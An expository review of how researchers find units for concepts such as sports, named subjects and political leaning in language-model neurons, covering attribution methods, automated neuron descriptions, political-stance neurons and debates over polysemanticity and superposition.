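The practical advantage is speed. Dai and colleagues took 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts, to search the 36,864 neurons of BERT-base, a Google model that fills in blanks. That is only feasible if each gradient computation covers many neurons at once, presumably by scaling a whole layer's coefficients together. In that case, the scores within a layer add up to the effect of switching off the entire layer, and a single neuron's score only approximates the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

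For each fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the method starts from several differently worded prompts with the answer left blank. For each prompt, it selects the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the top neuron, and then it keeps only those selected on most of the prompts. The second step is meant to remove neurons that respond to a particular wording. An average of 4.13 neurons per fact remained, but this is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact involves, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

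Switching these neurons off reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, compared with 1.5 per cent for a similar number of neurons that Dai and colleagues selected by activation alone. This comparison gives integrated gradients an advantage, because the method selects neurons for their effect on that same probability. In a fairer test on new sentences from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first part.

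A topic such as sports has no single correct answer, but one can instead measure effects on the probability that the next word belongs to a category, as Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) do in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. Their categories are parts of speech, but the probability of any word from a sports list would also work. In the model they use, Llama-3-8B, each neuron's activation is the product of two factors, one of which is a gate, and they vary the other. Some neurons matter for nearly every prediction. To remove these, they count how often each neuron scores highly for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and discard it if the counts don't differ significantly from the categories' shares of the data. At their significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty neurons unrelated to these categories would still pass by chance.

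Integrated gradients are still used to locate facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a version of them as its baseline, after comparing the precision reported in different papers. However, the results of any effect-based method may not hold beyond the chosen prompts and answers. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely after one question may be inactive when the same fact comes up in a story.

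### Searching written descriptions

The methods so far require a new search for every concept. An alternative is to describe every neuron once and then search the descriptions for "sports". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the descriptions for GPT-2 XL. They showed it the passages that activated a neuron most and asked for a short explanation.

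The most common way to score a description of a neuron is still to test how well it predicts the neuron's activations. A second language model, called the simulator, is given only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on "The coach praised the striker" are 0, 8, 1, 0 and 9. Given the description "people in sport", a simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, for a correlation of 0.99. Given "praise", it might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a correlation of −0.32.

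The description "nouns" would also score 0.99 on this sentence. Scoring therefore has to include ordinary text, where an overly broad description predicts activity that isn't there. Feldhus and Kopf also object that the simulator is itself a model nobody fully understands, so a high score may partly reflect its skill at guessing patterns.

OpenAI says in its announcement of the work that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting. A search through such explanations would miss many sports neurons and return many neurons whose explanations don't fit them.

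In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for the positive and negative poles. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each pole, scored them with a small simulator they had trained, and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, the scores of five sampled candidates ranged from 0.01, for "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", to 0.86, for a list of word fragments containing "ab". The average score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. At about $0.046 per neuron, describing the whole model would cost roughly $21,000, and each search afterwards would cost almost nothing.

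These scores mostly measure how well a description fits a neuron's strongest activations. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions on the 20 passages with the strongest activations and only five random ones. They note that the behaviours they want to understand sometimes depend on weaker activations.

We also can't infer from a good score what the neuron does to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons against both the text that activates each neuron and the neuron's causal role. According to the summary in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

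Gur-Arieh and colleagues' solution is to describe a unit by its effect on the model's output. One version gives the describing model the top and bottom 50 tokens of the unit's vocabulary projection. Another amplifies the unit on 32 random prompts and uses the tokens whose scores change most. They compared both with descriptions based on text that activates the unit, using two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge uses the description to pick which of three sets of generated text the model wrote with this unit amplified.

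For single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from activating text passed the input test 86 per cent of the time, and those from vocabulary projection 71 per cent. A meaningless description should pass about half the time, so these scores are roughly 36 and 21 points above chance. The order was reversed on the output test. For learned features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge picked the right text 49 per cent of the time with a description from activating text and about 56 per cent with one from projection, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best. Neurons and other feed-forward units remained hard to describe by their effects, and even the best methods reached only 45 to 50 per cent.

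Some newer systems use AI agents that test and revise their own descriptions of neurons. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to split a first draft into separate meanings and then rewrite the description of each meaning based on its simulation score. The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in three models. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and most of the gain came within five rounds. A search can then find a neuron through any of its meanings, but this method needs many more model calls.

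Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also automate the search. Their system takes a request such as "find features selective for Spanish text", assembles groups of prompts, and ranks features by how clearly their activations differ between the groups. This is response ranking with labelled text supplied by an agent. A second agent tests each description on 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't. In one case, it corrected a description about technology and troubleshooting for a feature that responded to informal French.

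They report that a revised description beat the original for 79 per cent of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the revising, and for 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. If an original and four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would win 80 per cent of the time by chance. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that revision helps, although examples like the French one show that it sometimes does.

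### How the methods compare

| Method | What it examines | Text or labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Output | Keywords only | One run per value vector, or one matrix multiplication |
| Average precision | Input | Hundreds of labelled sentences | One run per sentence |
| Sparse probing | Input | Labelled text with well-chosen negatives | One run per text, then many small classifiers |
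| Ablation | Output | Prompts with a target answer | One run per neuron and prompt |
| Gradient times activation | Output | Prompts with a target answer | One forward and one backward pass per prompt |
| Integrated gradients | Output | Prompts with a target answer | About 20 gradient steps per layer and prompt |
| Descriptions from activating text | Input | Large unlabelled text collection | About $0.05 per neuron, once |
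| Descriptions from output tokens | Output | None, or a few random prompts | At most two passes, plus a call to a describing model |
| Research agents | Mostly input | Large unlabelled text collection; agents write any labelled text | Many model calls per unit |

Scoring units by average precision takes little computing time. Suau and colleagues estimate that BERT-base processes a sentence in 9 milliseconds, so a concept with 1,500 sentences takes about 14 seconds on one graphics processor. Collecting and labelling the sentences is probably harder.

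If different methods found the same units, we could be more confident in each method. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) measured the agreement between six methods that rank units by their response. The simplest subtracts a unit's average activation on other words from its average on words with the concept. Another counts how often high activations coincide with the concept, and the remaining four train classifiers. The concepts were grammatical, such as parts of speech. The units were the 768 numbers in a layer's output in BERT and two related models. These are not neurons in the sense used here.

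The best-matched pair, the simple subtraction and one of the classifiers, shared 66 per cent of the units on their combined lists in one comparison, but agreement was typically much lower. In BERT, the six methods' average overlap with one another ranged from 9 per cent to 27 per cent, with the subtraction method the highest. For two lists of 30, an overlap of 27 per cent means that about 13 units appear on both. Random lists overlapped by only 2 per cent, so the methods clearly detect something real, but anyone who used a single list would miss many of the units that another method ranks as important.

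Agreement between input and output methods is probably lower still. Dai and colleagues' two lists of knowledge neurons must have had little in common, because switching off one list reduced the correct answer's probability by 29 per cent and switching off the other reduced it by 1.5 per cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions of each of 100 learned features, one from activating text and one from vocabulary projection. The two were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one was broader than the other or they covered different aspects of the feature. The sample only included descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement among all features may be lower.

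None of these comparisons includes FreeCtrl's positions, so they don't show whether (14, 1078) would rank highly on sports sentences, or whether GPT-2 medium relies on it to predict a sports word. Both would be easy to check in a model of that size.

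## What has been found for politics, sports and other concepts?

Researchers have reported units for subjects as narrow as the European Union and as broad as political leaning. A unit that seems to be "about politics" might respond to a word such as "senate", to the topic of politics in any wording, or to an attitude such as opposition to higher taxes. To tell these apart, a researcher needs political text that avoids the usual words, which separates topic from word, and texts that take opposite sides on the same issue, which separate attitude from topic.

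### Named subjects

The narrowest concepts come closest to having one neuron each. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) lists "entity cells", which are single positions matched to named subjects. The European Union is at (2, 12264), the White House at (1, 18670) and the football club Atlético de Madrid at (2, 10473). The paper rates the match as trustworthy for four of the six organisations and for 45 of 64 other entries, mostly titles of films, series and songs. It rates the match for *Doctor Who*, at (0, 1329), as not trustworthy.

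These positions are in the first few layers, where Geva and colleagues found that keys mostly detect surface patterns, so some of the cells may only detect words. The risk is greatest for titles that are also ordinary words. *Cars* and *Frozen* both have trusted cells, but a neuron that fires on every mention of cars is not a unit for the film. Testing these neurons on the same word in different senses, as Suau and colleagues did in their harder cases, would show whether each one detects the film or just the word.

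Single value vectors can also represent a named subject. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B for value vectors whose vocabulary projection clearly concerned one subject, such as Harry Potter. When they added random noise to such a vector, the model got much worse at questions about that subject, while its answers on other subjects changed far less. This is good evidence that the model needs the vector to answer questions about the subject. But Hong and colleagues picked vectors for their clear projections, so their results don't show how many subjects have their own vector.

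### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the neurons that the open model Pythia 2.8B uses to retrieve an athlete's sport, such as basketball for Michael Jordan. They used about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup down to five feed-forward layers, 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total. On a filtered set of names with two tokens each, these layers were enough to get the sport right 86 per cent of the time.

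The lookup is harder than it sounds, because the model can't just add up evidence from the first name and the surname. Suppose $f$ is a basketball score with one part for each name. Then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. If the two real players score 1 each, the two mixed-up names also have to score 2 between them, so at least one of them looks like a basketball player. A neuron can avoid this by counting the matching names and subtracting 1. "Michael Jordan" then gives 2 − 1 = 1, while "Michael Smith" gives 1 − 1 = 0.

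The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise a person's full name and add all the facts the model has stored about them. In that case, the neurons that matter for Jordan's sport should also matter for other facts about him. The team took nine facts about Jordan, replaced each neuron's activation with its average, and measured how much this impaired the model's recall of each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. Cutting the connections between the five layers also damaged the lookup, so the later layers must use what the earlier ones compute. The team concluded that it had mostly failed to work out how the lookup happens.

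One neuron, at position (5, 6045), did stand out. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89 per cent of the time (a measure called the AUC, for which guessing would give 50). Fixing the neuron at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so these values correspond to typical probabilities of 85, 75 and 57 per cent. The neuron clearly helps, but the model can usually name the right sport without it.

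The directions the unit reads and writes have a cosine similarity of 0.46, so part of what it does is amplify a baseball signal that is already there. But removing the baseball directions from its input lowered its AUC only from 89 to 83 per cent, so it also recognises baseball players in some other way.

On news text, one neuron fired in baseball contexts and to some extent for other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". It looks like a topic neuron only when the text is about athletes or comes from the news.

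Later work on other models also found a gradual lookup. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) trained classifiers (probes) to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Unlike *Fact Finding*, *Mechanistic Unlearning* also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected the result, so the lookup may not depend on feed-forward neurons alone.

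The more recent *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) extends this to other kinds of facts, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. It looks for a minimal set of layers that is enough to produce the answer, meaning that the set no longer produces it if any one layer is removed. It concludes that retrieval is redundant and distributed across non-contiguous layers. If the lookup of an athlete's sport is redundant too, the baseball neuron might matter more than the drop from 85 to 75 per cent suggests.

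### Topics as sets of neurons

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, looked for the neurons that Qwen3.8-27B uses to recognise what a text is about, which is a different task from retrieving one fact. The study covers topics, such as "politics and society" and ecology, and archetypes, Nordfors's term for patterns that recur in many fields, such as the tipping point. Each topic or archetype has a set of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the model's 1.1 million.

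To test the sets, Nordfors prompted the model to identify the pattern and subject of a short text. One text compares a deadlocked legislature to a jammed pile of grains. The intact model's answers were a jamming transition for the pattern and political science for the subject. With the politics set silenced, the pattern answer was similar, the glass transition, but the subject answer changed to the physics of amorphous solids. With the tipping-point set silenced, the subject answer was still political science, but the pattern answer changed to a metaphorical analogy. Silencing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer.

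The text is full of references to grains, strain and melting, which makes the switch to physics less impressive. A plainly written text about parliament would be a harder test. Another example suggests that silencing a set can do more than remove one concept. When the tipping-point set was silenced, the model called a description of a collapsing ecosystem pseudo-scientific nonsense and labeled its subject "Ecological Nonsense". The scoring method counted this as the right subject.

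Nordfors found that most neurons contribute to many topics, archetypes and languages, and that only the set as a whole separates one topic from another. Suppose, for example, that politics activates neurons A and B, ecology activates B and C, and sports activates A and C. Each pair identifies a topic, but no single neuron does. Silencing A and B would then remove all of politics, but also half of ecology and half of sports. Nordfors acknowledges this problem and adds that the sets carry only about half of the weight of their topic or archetype.

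The sets seem to track topics rather than English words, because Chinese, Spanish, Russian and French translations of a text matched a topic's activation pattern about as closely as another English text did.

It is unclear how often the separation works. Nordfors chose the published examples from a larger test, in which silencing an archetype's neurons usually removed the archetype but less often left the subject intact. The paper includes the sets, so others can test them, but it doesn't explain how Nordfors found them. A next step would be to silence the ecology set while the model processes the politics text. If the model still recognised politics, we could be more confident that the politics set is specific to politics.

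### Political leaning in neurons

A set of neurons that recognises politics need not distinguish left from right. To find neurons that do, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, compared models trained to take opposite sides. They used two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and six topics: crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning answers to the same questions. (Fine-tuning means further training on a small, specialised collection of text.)

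They then ran both copies on the same text and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(t) - a_i^{\text{left}}(t)\right)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The method selects roughly the top 5 per cent of neurons for each topic. It classifies neurons selected for all six topics as general political neurons, and the remaining neurons selected for each topic as specific to that topic.

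General political neurons made up about 4.35 per cent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 20,000 general neurons and 3,000 for each topic, so 87 per cent of each topic's list also appears on the other five lists. Zhang and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that the model has a general political stance. The overlap could also come from the score, which uses absolute differences and therefore favours neurons with large activations. A neuron that goes from 10 to 10.5 scores 0.5, while one that triples from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.2. Neurons with large activations might therefore top the list after any kind of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning two copies on opposite views about cooking, for example, would show how many of the 20,000 are related to politics.

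To test whether the neurons affect what the model writes, the researchers recorded the neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it answered questions. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1). Before the insertion, Llama-3.1-8B averaged −0.78 on race, so about 89 of 100 answers leaned left. Inserting the general neurons' activations moved answers to the right on all topics, while inserting the topic-specific neurons' activations did so mainly on their own topic.

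The second result is more convincing. Copying 20,000 activations from a right-leaning model might shift the answers regardless of which neurons were chosen, and Zhang and colleagues describe no control with randomly chosen neurons for this experiment. It is much harder to explain why 3,000 neurons would affect mostly one topic unless they were related to it. However, the labels are crude because the judge had to call every answer left or right, and the prompt asked the model to write from a leaning perspective, so the test did not allow for neutral answers.

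Fine-tuning a model on one topic also shifts its political leaning on others. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze the output weights of the general neurons during fine-tuning. The table shows the typical shift on the five other topics, averaged over the six training topics, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
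|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Freezing the general neurons reduced the unwanted shift by 33 to 40 per cent, while freezing random neurons made little difference or increased it. The paper reports a reduction of about 20 per cent, but in three of the four models this number matches the absolute drop on the scale (from 0.63 to 0.42, for example) rather than the percentage drop. Most of the shift remains by either measure, so changes elsewhere in the network must also contribute to it.

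Freezing more neurons doesn't reduce the shift on other topics. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on crime, that shift was 0.43 with a threshold of 5 per cent but 0.70 with 25 per cent. They suggest that the larger threshold separates general and topic-specific neurons less precisely. This can't be the whole explanation, because a neuron in the top 5 per cent for every topic is also in the top 25 per cent, so the original general neurons were still frozen. Perhaps the remaining neurons had to change more to fit the training answers.

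### Political leaning in attention heads and directions

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for political leaning in attention heads rather than neurons, using Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians and recorded the heads' outputs just before the model started writing. For each head, they then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the head's output numbers, to predict the politician's position from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They took the true positions from voting records.

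Each probe was tested on politicians it had not seen, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the predicted order is perfect. The best head in each model reached about 0.85, compared with roughly 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled positions. Many other heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8, so no model has a single head for politics. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised the correlation only to between 0.86 and 0.89, which suggests that the heads carry similar information.

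The prompts contained little besides a name, so the heads might track who a politician is rather than the attitude in the text the model is about to generate. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this with Llama-2-7B and two newer models. The best heads reached 0.83 to 0.88 when the models had to write a statement, and still reached 0.68 to 0.77 when the models only had to spell the politician's name backwards. Much of the signal is therefore present without any political task. The heads may reflect information the models hold about the politicians, or clues to party in the names, such as gender.

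Nourji also tried 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. The best heads were less accurate for them, at 0.42 to 0.67, than for US politicians of the same period, at 0.80 to 0.87. Nourji suggests that European politicians may appear less often in English training text. The heads that worked best for one group also tended to work best for the other, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. The correlation with the ranking from the spelling task was only 0.48 to 0.62, so recognising names doesn't fully explain the overlap.

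Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that the heads track attitudes too. Without retraining, their probes ranked 400 news outlets by political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. In essays that named no politician, a probe rated arguments for immigration as liberal and arguments against it as conservative. This comparison is the right one because the topic stays the same while the attitude changes, but the paper gives only selected examples.

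Adding the probes' directions to the heads' outputs also changed the slant of new essays. When 64 to 96 heads were altered at once, the correlation between the size of the push and the essay's slant was 0.61 in Llama-2 and about 0.4 in the other two models. Pushes in the later layers had almost no effect, even though Vicuna's most accurate head was in layer 24 of 32, so a head that reveals a model's leaning is not always a good place to change it. Nourji reports that Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that the direction helped to detect bias but not to simulate how people vote.

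Political party can also be read from the residual stream. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of about 0.94. Using the difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations as the direction gave an AUC of only 0.72.

Tam's direction probably mixes attitudes with topics, because the parties tweet about different things. One sparse autoencoder feature fires on complaints about the tax authority, immigration enforcement and censorship, and the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from Republicans. The top 30 for a feature about voting rights all came from Democrats. A direction that recognised only these subjects would separate the parties quite well. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn more generally, in *Fine-Grained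 Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that measuring political opinion on a single axis can confuse different concepts. Comparing tweets by both parties about the same bill would help to separate attitudes from topics.

Pushing the model along the direction sometimes changed the attitudes expressed in its text. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise when Tam pushed it towards the Democrats, and with a description of the policy as a nightmare for taxpayers when Tam pushed it the other way. But it produced text against repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it.

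### Sentiment and personality

The best-known unit for an attitude comes from a much older paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). Its network was recurrent, an older design that reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. The network learned only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, yet one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. That unit alone classified film reviews with about 92 per cent accuracy, almost as well as all the units together. Fixing it at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

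Personality traits appear to be harder to control. Harada and Hamada ranked neurons by their response to 60 questionnaire statements and tested the effect of changing those neurons. In the test, the model had to name the trait that a statement describes, such as extraversion. This measures whether the model recognises a trait, but is little evidence of its own personality. It also isn't clear that the neurons track the trait itself, because the extraversion statements include both being outgoing and being quiet, and a neuron that responds to both tracks the topic of sociability.

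Harada and Hamada raised the activations of neurons for one trait to near the top of their range and lowered those for the correct trait. When they did this to the top 30 per cent of neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a probe at that layer switched to the intended trait more than 80 per cent of the time for some traits, but the model's written answer almost never switched. Altering the top 30 per cent across the whole model, about 138,000 neurons, made the model write the intended trait more often, but still at most about half of the time. For some traits, it often wrote "extraversion" instead.

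A probe's reading is easy to change in this way because it is only a weighted sum of activations. The model's written answer depends on what the later layers do with those activations, so changing a probe's reading is weak evidence that a researcher can change what the model writes.

### Why narrow concepts may need fewer neurons

In these studies, a named subject can have its own position, a sport has a few helpful neurons among many others, and a topic or a political leaning involves tens of thousands of neurons. This makes sense because each neuron has only one value vector. One vector may be enough for Harry Potter, since "Hogwarts" and "wizard" are likely words in most texts about him. But political texts about a budget debate, a war and a leadership contest need different words, and no single vector can promote the right ones in all three. This may also explain why FreeCtrl can link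 "football" to one position but uses a large collection of vectors to steer text towards sports.

But the size of each set is poor evidence for this, because the researchers largely chose it. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 5 per cent, Harada and Hamada altered the top 30 per cent, and Nordfors added neurons until a set held about half of a topic's weight. With a threshold of 2.5 per cent, Zhang and colleagues would have found at most half as many political neurons. The studies of named subjects, by contrast, looked for single positions. A fair comparison would apply one method to both kinds of concept in the same model and count the neurons needed to produce the same effect.

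The sentiment neuron also shows that a broad concept can have a single unit. Sentiment applies to almost every product review and makes similar words more likely in most of them, so a single number for sentiment is very useful for predicting the text. One number may also capture political leaning, since Tam could read party quite accurately from a single direction. But a direction can combine contributions from thousands of neurons, so a concept that is easy to read from the residual stream may still be hard to locate among the neurons.

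## Does one neuron stand for one concept?

A sports unit would be easy to find if concepts and neurons matched one to one. The studies of topics and political leaning suggest that a broad concept involves many neurons. Each of those neurons could still have a single, narrower meaning, and anyone who wants to control a model through its neurons needs to know whether it does. If the "football" neuron at (17, 573) in GPT-2 medium also helped the model write recipes, strengthening it or switching it off would change what the model writes about food.

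Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons generally mix unrelated things. Work published in October and November 2026 has reopened the question.

### Neurons that fire on unrelated things

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Language models have such neurons too. One neuron in a small model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). The three neurons that together detect "social security" in Pythia are also polysemantic.

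Two projects from 2023 made individual neurons look like very poor units for interpreting language models. OpenAI tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and found about 1.7 per cent (roughly 5,200 of 307,200) interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that neurons look more interpretable with better tools and newer models.

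Both scores depend on the tools as well as the neurons. In the OpenAI project, a neuron with a clear meaning could score badly if GPT-4 described it poorly or if the simulator couldn't use a good description. A one-layer model is also unusual, because processing that would be spread across dozens of layers in a deeper model has to happen in a single set of neurons.

### The superposition hypothesis

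The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over several neurons and the concepts overlap. Suppose a layer has five neurons and represents each concept with a different pair. Five neurons form ten pairs, so the layer can represent ten concepts. Each neuron belongs to four pairs, so someone who studied it alone would see it fire on four unrelated concepts.

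Representing each concept by a combination of neurons fails when several concepts appear together. If politics uses neurons A and B and sports uses C and D, a text about both activates all four. A text about two other concepts, one using A and C and the other using B and D, would activate the same four neurons, so the two texts would look the same.

Larger layers have much more room. We can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and each concept as a direction in that space. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. For two random vectors of length 1, the chance that their cosine is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2)$. A set of $N$ random vectors contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs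 that are too close together is less than

$$N^2 \exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2)$$

This is no more than 1 as long as

$$N \le \exp(d\varepsilon^2/4)$$

If the expected number of bad pairs is below 1, at least one set of $N$ vectors must have none. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, as in GPT-2 medium, and a maximum cosine of 0.1 (angles between 84 and 96 degrees), the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. Raising the maximum cosine to 0.15 increases this to about ten billion. The calculation assumes that activations can take either sign, which is roughly true of gated neurons but not of GPT-2's.

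With superposition, reading one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other active concept. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each of these errors is typically about 1/64 of the true signal. Errors from $k$ active concepts partly cancel and add up to roughly $\sqrt{k}/64$ of the signal, which is 5 per cent for 10 concepts and about 50 per cent for 1,000. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. That is plausible for text, since few sentences combine unrelated topics such as hockey and tax law.

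The geometry shows that a network could store concepts this way, but not that any network does. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity we observe. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents sports as (1, 1) and weather as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, so it looks polysemantic, but only because the directions don't line up with the neurons. The two directions are perpendicular and there are as many neurons as concepts, so nothing is in superposition.

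Something like this may have happened in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so neurons can be poor units even when the better alternative uses no extra directions.

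### Cammarata's reply

Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he argues that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape they share. In another well-known example, a car detector's output seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as though the network were storing the car feature there. If so, some later neuron would have to recover that feature from the combination, but Cammarata reports that none does.

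A retraining experiment is more persuasive than either example. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret. The new network was no larger than the old one, so the mixtures should have remained if a shortage of neurons had caused them.

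He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had several neurons for specific kinds. If superposition were at work, we would expect the smaller networks to have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. But an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model, so it may be able to avoid superposition where a language model can't.

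From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. They found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find it hard to guess how the letters and the phrase are connected.

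The estimate that 90 per cent have one main function counts poles rather than neurons, so it sounds a little better than it is. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main function in only 81 per cent of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have two different functions, one at each pole. This matters little if we always record the sign of the activation, but it would be wrong to read the estimate as "90 per cent of neurons have one meaning".

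We also can't compare the 90 per cent directly with the 1.7 per cent from 2023. The older figure depended on how accurately written descriptions predicted a neuron's activations, while the newer one concerns the number of jobs at each pole, and the models differ too. Auditing GPT-2 XL with the new tools would show how much of the improvement comes from the tools and how much from the models.

### Where one job ends and another begins

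How many concepts a neuron responds to depends on how weak an activation we count. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period.

The choice of activation cutoff can change which concept a neuron appears to represent. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in some collection of text. Its activation is between 8 and 10 on 50 tokens that mention Trump, and between 1 and 2 on the other 950, which concern American politics in general. If we keep only activations of at least half the maximum, the neuron appears to respond only to Trump. If we keep the top 10 per cent of its firings, we get 100 tokens, half of which are about other political matters. With no cutoff, general politics accounts for 95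 per cent of the firings and about three-quarters of the total activation. Researchers using different cutoffs could therefore correctly describe the same data as showing a Trump neuron or a politics neuron.
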